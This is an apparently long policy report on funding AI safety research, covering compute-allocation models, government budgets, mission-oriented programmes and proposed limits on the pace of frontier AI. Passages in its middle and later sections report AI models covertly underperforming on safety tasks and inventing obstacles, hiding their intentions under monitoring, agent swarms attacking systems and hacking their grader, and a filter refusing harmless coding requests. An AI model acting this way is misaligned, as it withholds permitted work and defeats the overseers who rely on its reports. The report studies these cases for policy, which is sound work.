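Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies where a lab should find the chips. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months. Over 18 months it goes from a model that can automate coding to one that outdoes the best human experts, and the danger is that humans lose control of AI for good somewhere on the way. The danger at any moment is

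(state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

*State risk* builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, while *step risk* comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the lab makes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves all later danger. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets that probability at 75% at full speed with no change in policy, so H is about 1.39.

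A regulator wants more safety compute but can't cut the services customers would get during the 18 months by more than 11.5% (about 2.1 months' worth) or delay any milestone by more than a year. The compute can come from customers, which delays no new capability, or from capability research, which slows progress. Halving the research share, for instance, would delay the end of the period by 4.1 months.

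Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous step. At the allocation Gan uses for the comparison, taking compute from capability research cuts H by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when capability research is finished. If customers can use all of those chips, taking compute from research cuts H by 0.062 per unit of service lost, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers, so taking it from customers loses less service for the same cut in H. If they can use none of them, the figure for research rises to 0.111, and taking compute from research loses less service. The two options are equal when customers can use 63.5% of all compute after the period ends.

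| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, most safety work early | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |
| Research pays too, constant shares, freed chips useless to customers | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

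Early safety work does so well because it protects against all later danger, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and there are fewer chips. Letting the regulator also cut capability research improves the best result by at most 0.91 points at this budget. On these numbers, a government could change the direction of research without changing its pace.

Starting from 25% instead of 75%, the same kind of policy cuts the probability to about 14%. In both cases, H falls by about half. The starting probabilities are inputs to Gan's model. He took 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats 25% as the low end. The halving depends on another of the group's judgments, that safety rules would bring 75% down to 40%. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, an assumption he says makes safety research productive in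 his model. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would achieve much less should also expect less from the extra compute.

Whether the extra safety compute should come from research or from customers is less certain than the size of the gain. When more than 64% of compute goes to research, taking it from research does less harm however much customers can use, because each percentage point taken then causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 outside paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability work. That 73% includes free users, so the research share could be below 64%. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute money on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, so it went from above 64% to below it within two years. Research is also the better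 source once customers may lose more than 30.2% of their services, because each further chip taken from them then sacrifices too much service.

Gan's claim that a lab can take compute from customers without causing any delay is also doubtful, because he treats the growth of the lab's compute as given. Customers' payments help to buy next year's chips, and investors look at revenue before they supply the rest of the money. A lab that sold a fifth less would probably have less compute for capability research a year or two later, which would cause some delay. Gan also models a single lab, uses the one-year deadline to represent its rivals, and assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months. In one test where the danger continued afterwards, an allocation fixed in advance at the same budget left the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

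### What governments spend on safety research

Governments buy little of this compute. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and does safety research, has one of the largest public budgets for the purpose. According to the British science ministry (DSIT, 2025), that budget was due to fall from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year until 2030, enough to maintain current operations. Over the same years, the budget of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, rises from £8.8 billion to almost £10 billion. The funder has set aside £1.6 billion for AI over four years, its biggest single area of investment, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The £2 billion plan for carrying out the government's AI strategy was divided in a similar way, with £240 million for the institute and up to £500 million for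 a unit to build up British AI companies, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

The balance shifted in October 2026, after security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. If the £120 million covers the same four years, it raises the institute's budget by half. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts security at £415 million of the £621 million in itemised AI spending, including £70 million for a software vulnerability centre and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in resources for the biosecurity lab. Much of this supports the kind of defensive technology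 Buterin wanted, which protects people from AI without changing the models.

Much less goes to *alignment*, research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. The institute's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to about 60 teams in eight countries, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, supplied £5.6 million of this. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The UK AI Security Institute has since said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

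In October Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier labs use, pledged $250 million of compute over five years for British safety research. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) notes that the compute is to come from British cloud companies that run Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia had not yet agreed terms with any of them. Most will go to the wider safety community and some to Imperial College and two projects led by Oxford and University College London, for work on secure AI agents and on the security of models that anyone can download. The pledge averages about $50 million a year, more than half of the institute's planned annual budget. Five days earlier, Nvidia had promised four times as much to American universities, quantum computing and government cloud providers.

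American and European sums are smaller still. Besides CAISI's $10 million, the United States has a $20 million National Science Foundation programme on safe machine learning, announced in 2023 and funded partly by private philanthropy. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside experts to help it test models for dangers such as loss of control.

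| | Safety money | Set beside | Safety money per 100 of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute: £240 million, 2026–30 (before the October addition) | UKRI's AI funding: £1.6 billion, 2026–30 | 15 |
| Nvidia | Compute for UK safety research: $250 million, five years | US science: $1 billion, five years | 25 |
| United States | CAISI: up to $10 million for 2026 | Genesis Mission: over $5 billion in commitments | 0.2 or less |
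| European Union | AI Office testing contracts: about €9 million | Target for very large AI data centres: €20 billion | under 0.05 |

These ratios are rough because UKRI's money also pays for uses of AI in railways and medicine, the European target includes private investment, and CAISI and the AI Office mostly test models. In Gan's example, the lab starts with 10 units of safety compute for every 100 of capability compute, and the constant policy paid for by customers raises the 10 to about 30. Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Governments outside Britain are far below all of these figures.

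Even generous grants would be small next to what the labs spend. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The company estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of that year. If that week was typical, Anthropic's safety compute cost up to about $240 million that quarter, three times the British institute's planned annual budget. Public money probably does the most good in areas where labs have little reason to spend, such as biosecurity, independent testing and methods that any company can copy. Shifting the labs' own compute toward safety would take a rule or a promise. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to controlling very advanced AI, but it disbanded the team in charge less than a year later. The accord that the White House agreed with leading companies in September 2026 sets no amount, as Gan notes.

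### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Critics of differential development doubt that anyone can speed up safety research without also speeding up AI capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety work but later turned hard-to-control text generators into ChatGPT. In 2023 the physicist Michael Nielsen compared such techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Better control leads people to build more bombs, since nobody would build one that exploded at random.

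Suppose in the worked example that each unit of safety grants also raises speed by 1 point, and that each point of speed still reduces safety by half a point. The grants' net effect on safety falls from 2 points to 1.5. The government can still hit both targets with 1.25 units of grants, and it needs only 0.875 units of compute subsidy instead of 1.5. If each unit of grants raised speed by 4 points, their net effect on safety would be zero, and the government would have to take compute away from companies to reach its targets. Modest spillover therefore helps a government that wants both speed and safety, but spillover is a serious problem for one that cannot restrict compute or thinks AI is already moving too fast.

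The size of any spillover from safety research to capability depends on the kind of research. Richard Ren and colleagues provided early evidence in *Safetywashing* (2024), which reported that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability, so a company could appear to make progress on safety simply by training a bigger model. This finding is about measurement and doesn't show whether safety research itself speeds up capability.

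Later experiments give more direct evidence of this spillover into capabilities. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning during training and penalise plans to cheat on coding tasks. A moderate penalty made the trained model both better behaved and more capable, as the critics would expect, since a model that cheats on a test has not learned the task. Too strong a penalty taught the model to hide its intentions. The same year Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons from their models' training data. This made the models much harder to teach about such weapons afterwards. It did not make them worse at unrelated tasks, but it gave them no new abilities. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 reduced the model's usefulness, since it also refused harmless coding requests more often. Work on keeping models honest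 and on task seems to improve capabilities the most, and work on blocking particular dangers the least. A funder worried about speeding up AI could favour grants for the latter.

Gan modelled a regulator who has to fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works, and tried 13 possibilities for how it might work. In the ten where safety work did not advance capability, the regulator did almost as well as one who knew the truth, with a probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher. Where safety work did advance capability, the gap reached up to 5.9 points under the 11.5% budget if customers can use the freed chips. In that case new models arrive sooner and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would have used the rest of the budget to reduce the risk further. In his model, it was more useful to find out whether safety research has this side effect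 than whether it is unusually unproductive.

AI now does a growing share of the research, which creates a new difficulty. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capability research. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap between the two.

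The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, where OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company did not find the exact cause. These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and completed items are a crude measure of research. Still, if an hour of compute spent on safety produced only five-eighths as much as it should, then under Gan's assumption of square-root returns, a lab would need about two and a half times the compute to make up for it.

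OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Inspectors who checked only how many chips a lab had assigned to safety, as they might under a grant or a minimum share, could not have noticed it. OpenAI measured the gap by grading the results of the same work under both descriptions, and a public funder could require the same test.

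## Mission-oriented funding

A funder that wants to pay for graded results instead of chips has to decide in advance what result it wants. In *mission-oriented funding*, the government picks one concrete goal with a deadline and then pays for many possible ways of reaching it. The usual model is President Kennedy's 1961 promise to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

### What makes a programme a mission

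In a 2018 report for the European Commission, Mariana Mazzucato, the idea's best-known advocate, gave five criteria for a mission. It should be bold and matter to many people; have a specific, measurable goal with a deadline; be ambitious but realistic; involve people from different disciplines and industries; and leave room for several competing solutions. One of her examples was a hundred carbon-neutral cities by 2030, whereas Trump's goal of "global AI dominance" would not meet these criteria.

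One office directs the whole effort, and it can use almost any instrument:

- A *grant* pays for research before anyone knows whether it will work, so the public bears the risk of failure.
- A *prize* pays only a team that reaches the goal, so the teams bear that risk.
- *Procurement* means that the government buys a product for its own use, which can give a new product its first customer.
- An *advance purchase* is a promise to buy a set amount at a set price if the product passes a test. The company still bears the risk that the product fails, but not the risk that nobody wants it.

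A mission uses several instruments to pursue one target. Any single instrument that affects the target is enough to meet Tinbergen's condition, but Brainard showed that the others are still useful as insurance because the instruments' effects are uncertain.

Having more instruments than goals also gives the mission's director a choice, which can affect goals outside the mission. Suppose a mission has to raise speed by 3 points. In the worked example, 1.5 units of compute subsidy would do this but would lower safety by 1.5 points. Suppose the director could also promise to buy AI tools that pass safety tests, and each unit of these contracts raised speed by 2 points without affecting safety. Then 1.5 units of contracts, or any mix of subsidy and contracts totaling 1.5 units, would also meet the target. A director whom the president judges only on speed has no reason to prefer the contracts.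 The government could make safety a second target, but then the director would need two independent instruments again.

### Operation Warp Speed

Supporters of missions most often point to Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced on 15 May 2020. Its goal was 300 million doses of a safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. New vaccines had usually taken years, partly because companies build factories only once they know a vaccine works. Warp Speed paid companies to make doses while trials were still running, at the risk of having to throw some away.

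Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, and used different instruments for different companies. Moderna got almost $1 billion for development and another $1.5 billion for its first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money but signed a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Officials also used the Defense Production Act to get supplies to vaccine makers sooner.

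Backing several vaccines raised the chance that at least one would work. If each has an independent one-in-three chance of working, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the six works. If the two vaccines based on each technology always succeed or fail together, the figure drops to 70%. If all six shared one technology, it would be 33%, the same as for a single vaccine.

American regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's a week later, a third in February and a fourth in mid-2022. They never authorised the other two. Companies had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, according to Congress's Government Accountability Office, roughly a fifth of the mission's target. Most people still count the mission as a success because the vaccines arrived years earlier than usual. The mission cost about $18 billion, and at its worst the pandemic cost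 the American economy far more than that each month.

Two conditions made this possible. Researchers had already worked on mRNA vaccines and coronavirus proteins for years, so most of what remained was testing and production. Everyone also agreed on how to test a vaccine. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration told companies that a vaccine should prevent at least half of the cases that would otherwise occur. Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, so the vaccine prevented about 95%. Officials could promise Pfizer nearly $2 billion without judging its science themselves, because the trial would show whether the vaccine worked.

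### The case for missions in AI

In 2024 Mazzucato and Fausto Gernone applied the argument to AI in an essay for Project Syndicate. They wrote that rules such as the EU's AI Act are necessary, but that rules alone leave a few large companies to decide what the technology is for. They expect those companies to become gatekeepers, as Google and Amazon did, and charge ever higher fees to everyone who depends on them. They want governments to invest early alongside companies, with clear goals and conditions on the money, including a share of the profits for the public.

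Their main example is the internet. Its early designers, coordinated partly by the Pentagon's research agency, built a neutral network on which anyone could try out a new service. In the telephone industry, by contrast, the American government mostly just regulated private monopolies, and in 1955 AT&T persuaded the regulator to ban another company's device for reducing noise on the line. Their other example is GPS. The Pentagon built it for its own forces and deliberately degraded the civilian signal until the Clinton administration ended the practice.

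The internet and civilian GPS are good evidence that public design choices can matter for decades, but weaker evidence for missions, because neither came out of a programme with one public goal and a deadline. Mazzucato and Gernone don't propose a particular AI mission.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, made a related case in *The new politics of AI* before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It argued that AI agents are actors in the economy rather than tools, so governments can't just speed up their use and hope that the public benefits. IPPR wants "mission-based policies" that direct AI towards society's goals.

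The argument for mission-oriented funding, like the one for safety research grants, seems strongest for things that companies have little reason to build. Companies already spend so much on data centres that a mission to make AI models generally more capable would add little.

### A capability mission and a safety mission

The American Genesis Mission aims to speed up science with AI, while the British Safeguarded AI programme aims to make AI's work trustworthy. The American commitments are more than 50 times the British budget.

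| | Genesis Mission | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering | Let AI agents produce software and control systems with mathematical guarantees, and demonstrate this in critical systems |
| Period | A decade from November 2025 | Mid-2024 to the end of 2027 |
| Public money | Over $5 billion in commitments | £59 million |
| Milestones | At least 20 challenges within 60 days; a working platform for one of them within 270 days; a report every year | Demonstrations before the programme ends |
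| Change of course | From one department to more than 15 agencies | Two planned phases cancelled; focus moved to cybersecurity |

President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the mission to the Manhattan Project and presents it as part of a race for "global technology dominance". It calls for a shared platform of government supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents. It sets cybersecurity and vetting rules for the platform's users but no goal for the safety of the AI systems themselves.

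An executive order can't provide new money or legal powers (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*). The $5 billion pledged in July 2026 therefore comes out of agencies' budgets. The National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies would supply it, the president's science adviser told a House committee (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Pentagon expects to commit over $1.5 billion across 2026 and 2027, and the National Science Foundation will put $380 million into 20 automated laboratories, GovConWire reported. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has also said the mission needs more money from Congress and a law of its own to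 last (Axios, 2026, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*).

Companies have also promised support, and their commitments grew from over $800 million in July to $2.5 billion from 70 partners by December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). Much of this is computing credits and access to AI models, which cost the companies less than the list price.

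After a year, the mission has produced mostly awards. By October the Energy Department had chosen 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals, and the 12 larger ones announced that month, worth $159 million together, include a digital replica of a fusion reactor and a search for better ways to extract rare earths (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The most concrete product is Aires Tide, a test flight vehicle that the National Nuclear Security Administration designed with AI. In June, about two months before the 270-day deadline, the NNSA (2026) called it the platform's first tangible demonstration. The mission may therefore have met its most testable milestone, though the agency was describing its own work.

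The ten-year goal is harder to test because there is no agreed way to measure research productivity. Doubling it in a decade would require growth of about 7% a year, whereas Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that American research productivity had been falling by about 5% a year for decades. The White House has also described the aim as doubling the country's research output, which is a different goal because output also depends on spending. If research spending fell by 10%, doubling productivity would raise output to only 1.8 times its current level.

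The Institute for Progress criticised the mission for having 26 challenges when the Manhattan Project had one goal. It wanted the department to choose a handful and set numerical targets for them, as the department had done for nuclear power, where it aims to halve the time a project takes and cut operating costs by more than half. The July announcement lists 18 challenges, but they cover more ground than the original 26 and include childhood cancer, veterans' health and data from space telescopes. None has a numerical target or a date. Gil has since described a competition to build an error-correcting quantum computer that is useful to scientists by 2028. This competition fits Mazzucato's criteria better than the mission as a whole does.

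### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, who designed it, wanted to put powerful AI behind a "gatekeeper". The AI would propose a plan, say for balancing an electricity grid, together with a mathematical proof that the chance of harm stayed below an agreed limit. A simple, trusted program would check the proof, and the plan would go ahead only if the proof passed. The programme was meant to show that this worked in practice and so persuade governments to allow powerful AI to be used only in this way.

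The plan included £18 million, about 30% of the budget, for one team to train specialised AI models for the job. Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the team would start in early 2026 and report against technical milestones until the end of 2027. When applications were about to close, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, because commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have the same abilities. Dalrymple recalled in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call, and the money went to the tools for writing and checking proofs.

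The same happened to a second phase, for demonstrations in physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events disproved the programme's assumption that the most dangerous AI might never be openly available. In the programme's new thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

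The programme's groundwork so far includes one team's interviews with more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and its mathematical models of how those chains operate. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a provably correct firewall for power and water systems that now send their signals over the internet. There is good reason to think this can work, because a decade ago the Pentagon's HACMS project put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the software held up against professional attackers.

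### A test that everyone accepts

Warp Speed's parallel bets, advance purchases and overlapping stages could easily carry over to AI. Its agreed test is much harder to copy. Vaccine trials work because infections are common enough to count, whereas the AI disasters people fear most would be rare or happen only once. If an AI system runs 300 times without a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the chance per run is below about 1%, and only if the test runs resemble real use. That assumption would fail if the system behaved well because it recognised a test.

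Safeguarded AI comes closer than most programmes to having an agreed test, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. But a proof shows only that a program does what its specification says. Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will have to focus on checking the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme also funds research on who should decide what counts as acceptable risk.

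The change of course also made success easier to measure, because the programme went from planning to limit powerful AI systems to checking whether the software they write is correct. But even a perfect proof that a firewall is correct is no evidence that the model that wrote it would accept being shut down. The new programme is therefore closer to differential development, with a useful defence as its product.

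A government could already write an advance purchase contract for such a firewall, promising, for example, £50 million for one that runs at a real water company and that paid attackers fail to break within six months. ARIA's latest funding call has tracks for both builders and attackers. Nobody could yet write the same kind of contract for an AI model that stays under human control.

### What evaluations have found

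There is little rigorous evidence on missions. A 2021 OECD study found that missions had helped ministries agree on priorities, but that most were too new to judge by their results. Its 2024 study of missions for cutting carbon emissions found that research ministries still ran most of them, and that few had attracted much private money or involved the ministries that write regulations. Many missions therefore lack the variety of instruments that is supposed to distinguish them from ordinary research programmes.

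Academic reviews also find the evidence weak. Maral Batbaatar and colleagues, in a 2024 book of essays critical of missions, reviewed published accounts of mission projects around the world. Few examined what the money could have achieved elsewhere or what would have happened without the mission. Most were case studies, which people tend to write about successes such as Apollo rather than programmes that faded away.

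Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley measured the economic effects of the space race in places with space-related industries. Manufacturing grew there, but only about as much as it would have with other kinds of government spending. This weakens the common claim that missions pay for themselves through spillovers, though it does not mean that Apollo failed, since its goal was to reach the Moon.

Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied US Air Force contracts for small companies. In some competitions the Air Force specified what it wanted, and in others companies could propose anything they thought it would find useful. Companies that won open competitions were later more likely to attract venture capital and win further military contracts than similar companies that narrowly lost. Winning a competition with a specified topic had no measurable effect. Mazzucato could cite this as support for letting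 companies choose the solution, but her critics could reply that the Air Force did better when it let them choose the problem too.

### Can governments choose the right goals?

The economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) why a country that could put people on the Moon could not fix its inner-city schools. He argued that the Moon landing was a well-defined engineering problem, while people disagreed about what was wrong with the schools and what would help. In the "war on cancer", President Nixon's government treated an unsolved scientific problem like a Moon landing. Campaigners wanted a cure by 1976, and Congress passed a major law in 1971, but the American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. Controlling very advanced AI looks more like cancer in 1971 than COVID-19 in 2020, because researchers still disagree about which approach might work.

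Other critics worry less about how governments choose goals than about whether they can drop them. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six American attempts to develop commercial technologies, including a supersonic airliner and a new type of nuclear reactor. Most failed, and some kept their funding long after the evidence had turned against them, because their contractors employed people in many congressional districts. The Genesis Mission could face the same pressure. The Institute for Progress expects that cutting the mission's list of challenges would cause friction with the national laboratories that lost out and with their representatives in Congress. The Department of Energy boasted in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) that its call for proposals had drawn responses from all 50 states.

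Mazzucato replies that governments already choose directions, through means such as military research and tax breaks, so they may as well do it openly. In a mission, as she sees it, the government picks a problem and companies compete to solve it, and some failures are normal. The Energy Department lost most of a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early. Mazzucato objects that the public bore Solyndra's loss but got almost none of Tesla's gain.

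ARIA's decision to cancel a phase of its own programme is better evidence against Cohen and Noll, because it shows that a funder can drop an unpromising project within days. But cancelling was easy for ARIA because the agency is small, has unusual freedom from political oversight, and had not yet chosen the team that would have received the £18 million. A government would find it much harder to stop a $5 billion effort with 297 projects already under way.

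The two AI programmes also suggest that it is hard to find goals in this field that are both testable and neglected by companies. When success is easy to test, as it is for software that has to work or models that predict how a material will behave, companies can usually sell the result, and they often reach the goal first, as Dalrymple found. Companies have the least reason to invest in problems such as keeping advanced AI under control, for which nobody has a test. The best candidates for a mission are the exceptions that have a clear test but few paying customers, such as verified software for water systems and vaccines against viruses that nobody has yet released.

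## Limiting the pace of AI development directly

Researchers may need years to develop a test of whether a very advanced AI system will stay under human control. Some people conclude that governments should give them that time with a *pace limit*, a rule that directly limits how fast AI capabilities advance. Most safety rules require a developer to take certain steps with each model but let it start on the next one whenever it likes. A lab required to run more tests can hire more testers, run the tests in parallel and use its other chips for capability research.

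In the worked example, a compute subsidy and a safety requirement were enough to hit one target for speed and one for safety. Supporters of pace limits don't dispute the algebra, but they doubt that requirements and grants alone can produce enough safety, because safety research needs time as well as money. Researchers learn some things only by watching a model in use for months, and more funding doesn't shorten that. If they are right, a government that wants safety also needs an instrument to control speed.

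### The proposals of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

A week later the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan used in his model of safety compute, proposed specific rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four options, with example numbers:

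- *A pause.* Companies temporarily stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to make them spend all their compute on serving customers.
- *Compute floors.* Companies must use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else.
- *A lag on research models.* Companies may automate their AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
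- *A risk ceiling.* Independent assessors estimate the danger that each company creates, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

Compute floors raise the question of what counts as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would avoid this question by requiring companies to publish nearly all the code and results produced with the compute reserved for safety. A company that used those chips to build a stronger model would then give its methods to competitors. The lag addresses a different danger, that a model might sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. It would delay the model's use in research by months.

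The group suggests a pause as a stopgap, followed by either floors or a lag, and finally a risk ceiling. It prefers the ceiling in principle because it would let companies go faster when they had good evidence of safety and give them a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. But estimates of risk are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could do more harm with a ceiling than with the simpler rules. The group spent less than a week on these proposals and calls them tentative.

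In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

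Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes today's models are strong enough, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said coordination between companies would need government support, partly for legal reasons.

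On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes a law with five elements, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, but still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now, about a twentieth of the lag in the AI Futures Project's example. It has also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, as Lotz (2026) also reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

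### The White House Accord

Between Amodei's two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of safeguards:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats;
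2. an internal team that checks that the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development, and companies don't have to publish what their auditors find. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

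A company can keep every promise in the accord and still develop AI as fast as it likes. Whether that matters depends on how much of the danger comes from speed.

### Why competing labs don't slow down

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied this by putting three competing labs into his model of safety compute. The dangerous period still lasts 18 months at full speed, and the probability of catastrophe is still 75%. Each lab now chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research, while its safety share stays at 5%.

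A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps some value, and one also wins a prize, such as market leadership. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab with a one-year head start on two equal rivals wins it 55% of the time.

Suppose one lab considers finishing a month later. Let V be the fall in H, the total danger, if all the labs slowed down by a month. There are N labs, and the lab weighs one benefit against two costs:

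- The danger falls by only V/N, because its own research causes only one Nth of it.
- It waits a month longer for its reward, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
- It falls a month behind its rivals, which costs it κ(N−1)π/N. Here κ (kappa) measures how much each month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

It accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying everything by N gives the lab's hurdle for slowing down:

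V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

If all the labs slow down together, they get the full benefit V and still wait a month, but none of them falls behind and one of them still wins the prize. The industry therefore only needs V ≥ r for slowing down to be worthwhile.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The industry should accept another month of delay if the delay cuts H by at least 0.0025. A lab deciding alone needs a cut of 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.0825, 33 times as much. Almost all of the difference comes from the lab's risk of losing the prize.

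| | Compute for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race, 5% of compute on safety | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule on speed, at most a year's delay, 5% on safety | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule on speed, no deadline, 5% on safety | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

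Making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, five times as much as before, cuts the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. One reason is that five times the compute makes safety researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast. The other is that labs respond to safer models by racing faster, raising capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%, the most the rule allows. If they had stayed at 50%, the probability would be about 46% by the same equations, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction.

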